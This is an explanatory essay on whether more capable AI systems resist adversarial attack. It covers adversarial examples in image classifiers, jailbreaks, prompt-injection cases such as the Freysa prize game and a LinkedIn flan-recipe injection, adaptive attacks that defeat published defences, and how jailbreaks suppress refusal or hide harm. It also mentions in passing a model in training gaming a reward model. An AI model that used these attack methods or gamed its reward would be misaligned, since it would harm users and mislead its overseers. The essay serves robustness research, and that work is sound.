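# Does greater AI capability bring robustness to attack? The expectation and the evidence from language models and superhuman Go programs

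## What does it mean for an AI system to be robust, and what does scale add?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps working when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Research on it began with modest targets such as spam filters and grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how changes to photographs too slight for a person to notice made image-recognising neural networks give wrong answers. AI systems have since become far more capable, largely because developers built them bigger and trained them on more data, and many researchers expected them to become harder to fool as well. Whether they have matters because companies now give language models access to email accounts and private files. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, recounts a result that challenges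 this expectation, in which a program trained only to exploit its opponent's mistakes beat a superhuman Go program.

### Average case and worst case

A system's capability is its average-case performance, meaning how well it does on ordinary inputs for the tasks its developers had in mind. Benchmarks measure this by sampling. Worst-case performance is how the system does on the inputs an attacker would pick, and sampling is a poor way to find those. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure, but an attacker needs only one input that causes it.

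For image classifiers, a single symbol marks the difference. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a picture, $y$ its correct label and $L$ a penalty for wrong answers. Average-case performance is the expected value of $L(f(x),y)$ over many pictures. The worst-case version is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

where $D$ measures how far an altered picture $x'$ lies from the original and $\epsilon$ limits how much the attacker may change. The maximum stands for an attacker who finds the most damaging permitted version of every picture. Researchers can rarely compute it exactly, so they run the best attack they have and report the damage. A robustness score obtained this way is therefore a ceiling, since a better attack can only bring it down. Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a separate axis from performance, because small changes to the input could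 push classifiers of superhuman accuracy down to the level of random guessing.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeats, a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an invisible change to the photograph, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

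*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method used to make the panda image. The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moves every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that does. The paper explains that this works because the effects of the changes add up. If a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight of average size $m$ and sums the results, shifting every value by $\epsilon$ in the right direction changes the total by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture 200 pixels square contains 120,000 values, so changes too small to see can produce a large change in the total.

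A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A game from November 2024 gives a harmless version. Players paid to send messages to Freysa, an AI agent under instructions never to hand over a prize fund. After 482 attempts by 195 players, one of them talked it into transferring about $47,000, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. (The ban stood in Freysa's instructions and not in its training, so the match with a true jailbreak is loose.)

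In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model will read on another person's behalf. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in his LinkedIn profile asking any language model to include a recipe for flan. NDTV's *Job Seeker Outsmarts AI Recruiters With Flan Recipe Trick* (2025) reported that he then received a recruiter's message containing a job opportunity and a flan recipe. The same trick can make an assistant leak private data or delete files. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user, from jailbreaking, in which the user defies the model's designer.

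### What the attacker knows and may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of how it works but can often still send it queries. Gray-box attacks lie in between. An attacker who has a language model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to failure. Someone with access to the output probabilities can see whether an attempt came close. An ordinary user of a chatbot sees only the text it returns.

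Even an attacker with no access to a model can build the attack on a different one and hope that it carries over. This is called transfer. Szegedy's group had already noticed that models of different designs, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a design that is safe only while secret does not stay safe for long. That assumption held for Freysa, whose instructions and source code anyone could inspect, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted on his blog.

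Limits on what an attacker may do are harder to set for text than for images. Researchers on image classifiers commonly let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that no such limit makes sense for jailbreaks, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it. Success is also harder to score, because deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, whereas an image label is plainly right or wrong. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, and some of these automatic judges count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even a useless one. Attack success rates (the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attacker succeeds) are therefore seldom directly comparable across studies.

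### Defences and adaptive attacks

The best-known defence is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model, collect the inputs that fooled it, add them to the training data with the correct answers, and repeat. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on a network that reads handwritten digits, and its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network misread one, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%. Adversarial examples also still transferred between the original network and the adversarially trained one, though less reliably. Those made against the original fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, and those made against the adversarially trained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time.

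Those figures come from testing the network against the attack method used to train it, so they don't show how it would fare against a different attack. An adaptive attack is designed or retrained to beat a particular defence, and Carlini and colleagues regard any evaluation without one as fundamentally flawed. They give the example of gradient masking, in which a defence scrambles the gradient, the calculation many attacks use to decide which way to change each input value. The standard attack then fails and the defence looks strong. But the dangerous inputs are all still there, and an attacker who knows about the scrambling can find them by querying the model and observing its outputs.

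Adapting an attack to a defence takes close reading as well as computing power. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined the papers behind 13 defences for reasons each might fail, and built its attacks from those hypotheses. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues did something similar with 12 defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences emphasised the user's own request over the untrusted text around it. A benchmark's fixed attacks beat them as rarely as 1% of the time, while an automated search adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time.

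Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing budgets and did not set out to measure how much effort each successful attack took. Their result rules out strong claims for those 12 defences, but it might not distinguish a defence that makes attacks take a hundred times as much effort from one that does nothing.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attack works 0.1% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. If $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

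$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.001$, a model resists 99.9% of attacks. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10% over a hundred attempts, about 63% over a thousand, and more than 99% over five thousand. The model is nearly safe against someone who tries once, but it will probably fail against a script that can send a thousand messages overnight.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's tests of prompt injections on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula would predict about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. One likely reason for the shortfall is that some targets are harder than others. In the extreme case, where attacks always worked on 4.7%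 of targets and never on the rest, further attempts would not help the attacker. Learning from each failure has the opposite effect, because it makes an attacker's later attempts more likely to succeed.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the rate by the 200th attempt to 57.1%.

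A long run of failed attacks is limited evidence of robustness. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%. At that rate, a thousand further attempts would still have a 39% chance of at least one success. The bound also covers only attackers like those who took part. Willison (2026), writing about 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection, accepted that models had become much harder to attack this way but saw no guarantee against a more sophisticated attack.

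### What grows when a system scales

"Scale" can refer to several quantities. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and people usually mean their count when they talk about a model's size. Data is the amount of material the model learns from, and training compute is the amount of arithmetic done during training. Inference-time compute is the amount done while answering, for instance when a language model reasons at length before replying or a Go program examines more positions before a move. Context length is how much text a model can take in at once. Parameters, data and training compute are fixed before an attack begins. The system uses inference-time compute and its context during the attack, and a longer context gives the attacker more room to write.

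These quantities tend to grow together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A new commercial model may be larger than its predecessor and also have had better data and more safety training, so any of these could explain a fall in attack success. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) avoided much of the problem by using Pythia, a family of models with similar designs, trained on the same data by the same procedure. Training compute still rises with size, since a bigger network does more arithmetic on the same text.

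A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from one or more of these quantities. The term became central to AI after 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues showed that parameters, data and training compute predict a language model's performance accurately. A typical law has the form

$$L = aN^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next piece of text), $N$ is the number of parameters, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Taking logarithms gives $\log L = \log a - b\log N$, the equation of a straight line with slope $-b$. That is why these charts use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 million parameters to 10 million is as wide as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion.

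A straight line on such a chart can look like rapid progress even when returns are diminishing steeply. With an illustrative value of $b = 0.1$, multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the loss by about a fifth, and halving the loss takes 1,024 times as many parameters.

The loss in such a law is an average over ordinary text, so the law doesn't predict how a model will handle inputs chosen by an attacker. Robustness has to be measured separately, and it could rise or fall with scale. Howe and colleagues mention that larger models gave the popular wrong answer more often on questions about common misconceptions. Attack success rate is also awkward to plot, because it must lie between 0% and 100% and flattens near both ends. If an attack succeeds nearly every time on every model in a study, the chart shows no trend, even if the larger models take more effort to break.

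### Misreading an input and dropping a refusal

The panda and the jailbreak are different kinds of failure. The system misperceives its input in the panda case, whereas a jailbroken model may understand the request and answer it anyway. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) makes a similar distinction between jailbreaks, which aim to draw out a capability the model has, and earlier attacks, which aimed to cause an error.

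Greater capability does not always prevent misperception, though one might expect a system that sees better to be harder to deceive. In 2021 OpenAI reported that its vision model CLIP could mistake a dog for a piggy bank when dollar signs appeared in the picture. The attack depends on CLIP's ability to read, so it would not have worked on a model that couldn't.

Wei and colleagues argue that scaling alone will not stop attacks that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse, and they give two reasons. First, developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, as well as to be safe, and a prompt can put those objectives in conflict. Adding parameters does not remove that conflict. Second, safety training covers much less varied material than the rest of training, so a model may be able to follow a request in an unusual encoding without having learned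 to refuse it. Scaling could make this problem worse, because a more capable model can read more encodings. Both reasons are based on how training works, not on tests of scale. The experiments in *Jailbroken* tested attacks on three commercial models and did not vary size.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later looked for the two failures inside models by comparing their internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. One pattern of activity tracked whether a request was harmful, and another tracked whether the model would refuse. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern on a harmless request made the model classify the request as harmful. Strengthening the refusal pattern tended to make the model refuse without changing how it classified the request. With some jailbreaks, the refusal pattern weakened while the harmfulness pattern stayed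 strong.

Other jailbreaks do hide the harm. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three jailbreaks on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. A role-play attack suppressed only the refusal signal, a rewording attack suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. Once the model began to answer, the harmfulness signal came back in all three cases, though more weakly for the code attack, and too late to stop the answer. A jailbreak can therefore work by hiding the harm or by suppressing refusal, and better comprehension might defeat the rewording attack without affecting the role-play attack.

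Chua and colleagues then trained the model so that the two signals rise together. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 without making the model larger, which suggests that much of the weakness came from a missing link between recognition and refusal. However, they measured this gain on standard jailbreaks, and attacks designed to get around the new link may succeed more often.

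## Who expected capability to bring robustness, and what exactly did they expect?

In its March 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI wrote that people working on AI safety had often assumed adversarial robustness would come naturally as systems grew more capable and general. FAR.AI named nobody who held this view. Other writers who state the belief also tend to attribute it to someone else, and the named people who came closest to it made narrower claims.

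### The belief in print

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) contains one of the plainer statements of this expectation. The paper says it might seem logical that classifiers fail on adversarial examples because their training sets are too small to cover rare cases. One might then suppose that the problem would fade as models and datasets grew. The paper presents this as a tempting idea but does not endorse it.

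*Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety, lists a fuller version among dubious arguments. According to this version, driverless cars had not spread widely because they were not robust enough, so making them robust would make them more capable. A model that withstands attack must have better internal representations and generalise better, and generalising well is the essence of intelligence. Scaling models up and making them more intelligent would therefore make them robust automatically. The last step doesn't follow, because a capable system need not be robust even if every robust system is capable.

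Some public claims about scale sound similar but are not about robustness to attack. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that larger models are easier to direct, according to MSPoweruser's *Will AI Get Out of Control as it Gets Bigger?*. He was responding to fears that AI would become harder to control as it grew. An attacker might also find such models easier to direct.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a more relevant prediction in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he said that more powerful systems would probably be easier to interpret, because they would learn features broadly similar to the ones people use. A feature is a property of the input that a network responds to. His examples included objects, causes, three-dimensional space and deception. He reasoned that a system trained on a narrow task can rely on cues that are little use elsewhere,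 which is why people don't rely on them, while training on a much wider range of material would favour features that are useful across all of it. He said this was mostly intuition, and he thought systems would eventually move beyond human features.

Shah offered the prediction as one reason researchers would find it easier to notice when something was wrong with a system. He didn't mention adversarial examples in the interview. To extend the prediction to robustness, one has to assume that attacks succeed because models rely on features that people don't use.

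### Why robustness might follow from capability

That extra premise has some support for image classifiers. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes a theory from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They proposed that classifiers pick up fine pixel patterns that people don't notice but that do help to predict the label. An attacker can alter such a pattern without changing what a person sees. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, which often give them the same wrong label. Santurkar (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, likewise attributes the brittleness largely to models solving classification tasks differently from people. If greater capability brought human-like concepts, attacks of this kind should become less effective.

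But the theory also gives a reason for pessimism, because the patterns improve accuracy on ordinary images. Ordinary training therefore rewards a model for using them, and a bigger model might just learn more of them. Aleksander Madry's lecture slides from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, describe the human and machine methods of classification as equally valid, so nothing pushes a model towards the human one. In the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, readers discussed a very large image classifier that relied on shape over texture 87% of the time, not far from the human figure of 96%. Even a commenter who expected machine and human vision to converge with scale accepted that this classifier still had adversarial examples, though they would look less strange to people.

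Another version of the expectation is about geometry. A classifier computes a function of its input values. If it has barely enough parameters to fit its training examples, the function may have to bend sharply to pass through all of them, and wherever it is steep, a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output. Extra parameters leave room for a smoother function through the same points. To see why smoothness would help, let $g(x)$ be the lead that the correct label has over its nearest rival on input $x$, and suppose that for any altered input $x'$

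$$|g(x')-g(x)| \le K\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The constant $K$ limits how steep the function can be. To change the answer, an attacker must bring the lead down to zero, which takes a change of size at least $g(x)/K$. Halving $K$ doubles this minimum if the lead stays the same.

One commenter cited a theorem of this kind in an online discussion that touched on KataGo, the superhuman Go program that FAR.AI's researchers attacked. The commenter argued that small networks may be unable in principle to be robust, which would explain why so many defences had failed, and that much larger networks might be enough. However, even if a network is large enough to represent a smooth function, training is not guaranteed to find one.

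A third line of reasoning comes from games. David Silver led the development of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. AlphaGo had what Silver called delusions, persistent errors in judging certain positions. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, he said the cure was to trust trial-and-error learning to correct its own mistakes. His team had collected 100 positions that produced delusions, and the trained AlphaZero judged all of them correctly without extra training on them. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order. Doggers quotes him in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* as saying that the only way to remove errors from a complex system is to let it correct them itself.

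Silver was talking about errors in general and did not promise that such a program would resist an opponent designed to exploit it. The errors in the 100 positions were also ones his team already knew about. Self-play corrects mistakes that make the program lose games against itself, so if both copies misjudge the same rare kind of position, neither may ever learn to steer the game there, and the mistake can survive. Silver's one falsifiable prediction was that AlphaZero with more computing power would beat the existing version 100–0, and that later versions could do the same to their predecessors for the rest of his life. This could come true even if every version lost to an opponent designed to exploit it, because beating a predecessor is a test of general strength.

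FAR.AI's researchers shared some of this confidence. They chose to attack Go programs because they expected such programs to be unusually hard to exploit. In Go one player's gain is the other's loss, so developers design programs mainly to withstand an opponent. KataGo also searches before each move, and with unlimited search it would play perfectly. Real programs can search only a tiny part of the game, and the researchers' attack worked even against a great deal of search.

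In language models, the counterpart of search is reasoning at length before answering, which might let a model notice that it is about to break a rule. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes a conditional version of this expectation, called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, extra computation at answering time can greatly improve performance under attack if training has equipped the model to enforce its security rules on the attacker's input. If that input is too unlike the training data for the model to apply the rules, more reasoning may achieve little.

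A more modest version of the expectation is that scale helps by making adversarial training more effective. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that size alone did not reliably make language models more robust, but that adversarial training worked better on larger ones, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continued. The outlook for image classifiers was worse. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computing power improved adversarial training less than it improved standard training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that current methods would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to match people on one set of small images.

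Finally, advanced systems might repair themselves, or do the research that makes repair possible. In its essay, FAR.AI allows that a vulnerable system with good aims might not be dangerous if it could improve itself enough to fix its flaws. AI that automates research would also make work on robustness cheaper, and an economy that depended on AI would have more reason to pay for it. FAR.AI compares this with cryptography, where codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for decades. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken by 1999, largely because its keys were too short, but the standard adopted in 2001 was still believed secure when FAR.AI wrote. However, vulnerable systems would have to exist before any could repair themselves, and somebody would have to protect them in the meantime.

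### What would count as evidence

One commenter on FAR.AI's essay suggested asking for testable predictions from people who expect capability to solve the problem, preferably predictions about systems whose failures would not be catastrophic. The six versions of the expectation lead to different predictions.

| Expectation | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger models fit smoother functions | Among models trained alike, larger ones need bigger changes to the input before they fail | Equally small changes fool the larger models |
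| Better models learn human-like concepts | As models' features come to resemble people's, the attacks that still work also tend to confuse people | Models' features become more human-like, but inputs that no person would misread still fool them just as easily |
| Self-play removes weaknesses | Only opponents that play well in general can beat the program | An opponent that plays badly in general beats it reliably |
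| Search or reasoning catches errors | Attack success keeps falling towards zero as the system computes for longer, even after the attacker adapts | Attack success levels off, or an adapted attack restores it |
| Scale makes defensive training work better | The same share of extra training protects larger models more, including against new kinds of attack | The protection covers only the attacks used in training, or costs defenders ever more than attackers |
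| Advanced systems repair themselves | Their repairs hold up against attackers who know about them | Attackers get past each repair at about the same cost as before |

A fair test has to use adaptive attacks and give attackers similar resources against each model, since an attack developed on a smaller model may fail on a larger one only because it transfers badly.

Robustness could also improve with scale and still fall further behind capability. FAR.AI's essay proposes comparing the slopes of two scaling laws, one for capability and one for robustness. If the robustness slope is shallower, the gap between average-case and worst-case performance widens as systems grow. Equal slopes would keep the gap constant, and a steeper robustness slope would close it. A finding that larger models are somewhat harder to fool therefore supports only the weakest form of the belief and leaves open whether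 scale will ever solve the problem. Howe and colleagues thought researchers could use scaling laws to identify which weaknesses will disappear with enough scale and which need new algorithms.

### Reasons for doubt

Accuracy and robustness may trade off against each other. In its essay, FAR.AI cites theory and experiments for this, and calls the lost accuracy a "robustness tax". DensePure, a leading method in 2022 for making image classifiers provably resistant to small changes, classified only 84% of unaltered images correctly, a level that ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. Another defence, DiffPure, lowered accuracy on a set of face pictures from 99.43% to 94%. FAR.AI inferred that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially likely to be vulnerable.

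Capability and robustness can both rise over time even if they trade off at any one moment. According to the essay, developers could build a system that is more capable than they need and then give up some of that capability for robustness. They would have to want robustness enough to make that trade.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a different reason why the weakness might persist. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping form, called superposition. Changing the input to affect one feature then disturbs others, and attackers can exploit this interference. Larger networks have more dimensions, but predicting internet text involves a long tail of useful concepts, so the number of features to store also grows. The paper offers this as a conjecture about large models and leaves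 open whether interference explains attacks on the leading ones.

New abilities can also open new routes of attack, as CLIP's ability to read did. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI suggested in an October 2024 talk that jailbreaks based on personas and social engineering might work better on more capable models, because those models pick up more spurious correlations in their training data. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) contrasted these with attacks that add a string of odd-looking text to a prompt. He thought good internal representations and enough adversarial training should be able to deal with the strings. If he is right, scale could help against one kind of jailbreak while making another worse, and an average over both would hide the difference.

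Attackers also become more capable, but *Safetywashing* lists as dubious the "red queen" argument that greater intelligence therefore can't make robustness easier. Stated that strongly, the argument assumes that attackers and defenders always gain equally, and whether they do has to be measured. FAR.AI's essay treats a constant balance between attack and defence only as a natural starting guess. It says it would be surprising if the systems of 2040 fell to attacks from around 2020, but they might well fall to more sophisticated attacks developed in between. Gleave added that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets, so attackers have reason to spend more on them.

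### FAR.AI's probabilities

FAR.AI estimated when the problem would be solved relative to the arrival of transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It gave subjective probabilities of 20% to a solution before transformative AI, 45% to a solution afterwards, and 35% to the problem never being solved. These figures imply a 65% chance that the problem is eventually solved, but an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives without a solution.

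The 20% reflected the chance of an unexpected insight or of steady progress alongside capability. In the essay, FAR.AI accepted that capability often helps, for example when classifiers first train on a large general dataset, and that many failures look like plain incompetence. KataGo, for instance, is known to have trouble with positions that need careful counting. FAR.AI also found it plausible that current systems only imitate intelligence and that truly intelligent ones would not have these flaws, but pointed out that this offers more comfort to people who think transformative AI is decades away. People who expect it soon have to weigh that hope against a decade of limited progress.

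Much of the 45% rested on the self-repair argument, since transformative AI would bring both money and automated researchers to the problem. The essay supported the 35% with the example of people, whose intelligence has not protected them from manipulation. Some cult members have lost their possessions, their liberty and even their lives. Perfect robustness is possible in narrow settings. For example, a tic-tac-toe program that searches every line of play can't be beaten. FAR.AI thought that even limiting exploitability would be much harder in open-ended settings.

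FAR.AI deliberately set a low bar for these estimates. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. Attackers might still be able to trick a system into giving them 10% more in every trade. They could even divert most of its resources for a while, as long as the damage was not permanent and they eventually ran out of tricks. Image classifiers could all still mistake pandas for gibbons. Because the bar is so low, the 35% is more pessimistic than it first appears.

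One commenter objected that a system could meet this definition because nobody tried to exploit it. An AI that had taken over the world would count as a success, since it would no longer be exploitable. The commenter wanted to distinguish more clearly between systems that attackers cannot exploit and systems that they will not exploit, and suspected that for some people the importance of the research depends on that distinction.

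Another commenter questioned how much robustness was needed. FAR.AI worried mainly about AI systems that help train or check other AI systems. One example is a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings and then scores another model's answers during training. The model in training may exploit the reward model by finding answers that score highly without being good. The commenter argued that this is tolerable if people keep rating new answers and correcting the reward model, and that larger models need fewer corrections. Someone who replied partly agreed, but warned that people might have to correct most exploits one by one, which could take far more ratings than anyone can collect.

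### Gleave's question

Another commenter doubted that transformative AI was the right dividing line, since the danger might come earlier or later. In a 2024 talk, Gleave instead drew the line at the first models capable of serious, large-scale harm. He asked whether the relatively simple jailbreaks that worked in 2024 would still work on those models.

He separated this from the attacks already happening. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that ChatGPT, given a link to a page containing a prompt injection, could leak a password from the user's earlier chats. Gleave saw this as a familiar kind of computer security problem, like other password thefts, and was fairly confident that people would solve it. He was more worried about capabilities such as help with biological weapons, where OpenAI's o1 had just become the first model to reach a "medium" level.

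The answer depends partly on timing. Scale might eventually make models very hard to jailbreak, but the answer would still be yes if a model that could help kill large numbers of people came first. Gleave thought the outcome was far from obvious. Researchers had written about 10,000 papers on adversarial examples without solving them, but other problems had also resisted more than a decade of work before being overcome with more computing power and data.

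## Did larger image classifiers become harder to fool?

Larger image classifiers handle odd colours, partly hidden objects and other changes that nobody designed to fool them better than smaller ones do. Size has helped against changes that an attacker chooses mainly when developers also used adversarial training, and the gains have been slow.

Most of the evidence comes from three sets of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits in near black and white, CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes, and ImageNet contains over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers report a classifier's ordinary accuracy (the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly) and its robust accuracy (the share it still labels correctly under attack).

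### Natural changes and chosen changes

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured how often they misread images altered by random shifts in colour and brightness, translucent geometric patterns or standard corruptions, as well as artistic renderings of familiar objects. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a fall of 13.4 percentage points in this failure rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a fall of 3.2 points. The larger models had usually seen more data as well. In a fit that included both factors, size accounted for 12.5 points and data for about half a point. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed 10.3% of the time. It was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and did slightly better than models trained on about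 155 times as many.

Despite the paper's title, this is evidence about average-case performance on unusual images. The researchers applied the same kinds of change to every model and never used a model's gradient to find the most damaging one. They say future work should test gradient-based attacks.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports that an ordinarily trained network labelled 96.0% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the usual limit, the network's accuracy fell to 0.0%.

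### Why robustness takes a bigger network

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave a geometric reason why robustness might require a larger network. Each image can be treated as a point in space. An ordinary classifier has to separate the points of one class from those of another, and a straight line may be enough. A robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout a small box around each point, because the box contains every altered version of the image that the attacker may produce. A straight line that separates the points can still cut through the boxes, in which case the boundary has to bend around them. A small network may be unable to represent such a boundary.

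To test this, they trained networks of different sizes against projected gradient descent. This attack takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and moves back inside the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. On MNIST, the researchers repeatedly doubled the size of the network. The smallest networks could learn the digits with ordinary training, but when trained against this attack, they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks trained against it learned the digits and resisted the attack. Larger networks were also somewhat harder to fool without adversarial training, but the researchers describe this benefit only for single-step attacks, and it was greatest when the permitted change was small.

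On CIFAR-10, the best network trained by Madry et al. (2017) was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images and 45.8% accurate under attack. They called this far from satisfactory, but they expected larger networks to do better and hoped that robust models were "within current reach".

### Why it also takes more data

A year later, the obstacle on CIFAR-10 appeared to be extending robustness from training images to new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that could label nearly all of its training images correctly even under attack. Its accuracy under attack on new images was 47%, about 50 points lower. The network was evidently large enough to be robust on the images it had seen.

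They explained the gap with a simple mathematical model. Each image consists of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Each number is the sum of a signal of size about 1, whose sign depends on the class, and random noise of size up to about $d^{1/4}$. With 10,000 numbers, the noise can be about ten times as large as the signal. Even so, a single labelled example is enough to train a 99% accurate classifier, because the classifier combines thousands of weak signals.

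That classifier is easy to attack, however. It has learned its weights from one noisy example, so most of each weight is noise. The genuine evidence for the correct class adds up to about $d$. An attacker who shifts every number by $\varepsilon$ against its weight changes the total by about $\varepsilon \times d \times d^{1/4}$, which exceeds $d$ once $\varepsilon$ is larger than $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. To withstand the attack, the learner therefore needs roughly

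$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples, leaving out constants. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor, whatever kind of classifier it produces. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, an image with four times as many numbers takes about twice as many examples to classify robustly, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

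Real images are more complex, and the amount of extra data needed depends on what they look like. In a second model, where every number is either +1 or −1, rounding each number to the nearer value erases any small attack, so one example is again enough. This may be why MNIST was comparatively easy. Adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. These results support the case for scale, provided that scale means more data as well as more parameters.

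### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connected the number of parameters to the amount of data. Their theorem is about smoothness. As before, $K$ measures how steeply a network's output can change with its input, and the defender wants it small. Suppose the network has $p$ parameters and learns from $n$ examples, each with $d$ dimensions. If it fits the training labels more closely than their random noise should allow, then with high probability

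$$K \ge C\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variation in the labels that the inputs cannot predict, $\delta$ is how far the network's average squared error falls below $\sigma^2$, and $C$ stands for constants and logarithmic terms. A network can fit $n$ examples with about $n$ parameters, but it needs about $nd$ to fit them smoothly.

The proof uses the fact that, for many distributions of high-dimensional inputs, a smooth function gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. The chance that a given function of steepness $K$ fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/K^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, $p$ must be at least about $nd/K^2$, which rearranges to the bound.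 *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) later proved versions that drop the assumption about how the inputs are distributed.

MNIST has 60,000 training images. Each has 784 pixels, but images of digits vary in far fewer independent ways. If the effective dimension $d$ is 100, then $nd$ is 6 million. For a network with 60,000 parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is $\sqrt{100} = 10$, and for one with 6 million parameters it is 1. Making the network a hundred times larger therefore lowers the minimum steepness by a factor of ten.

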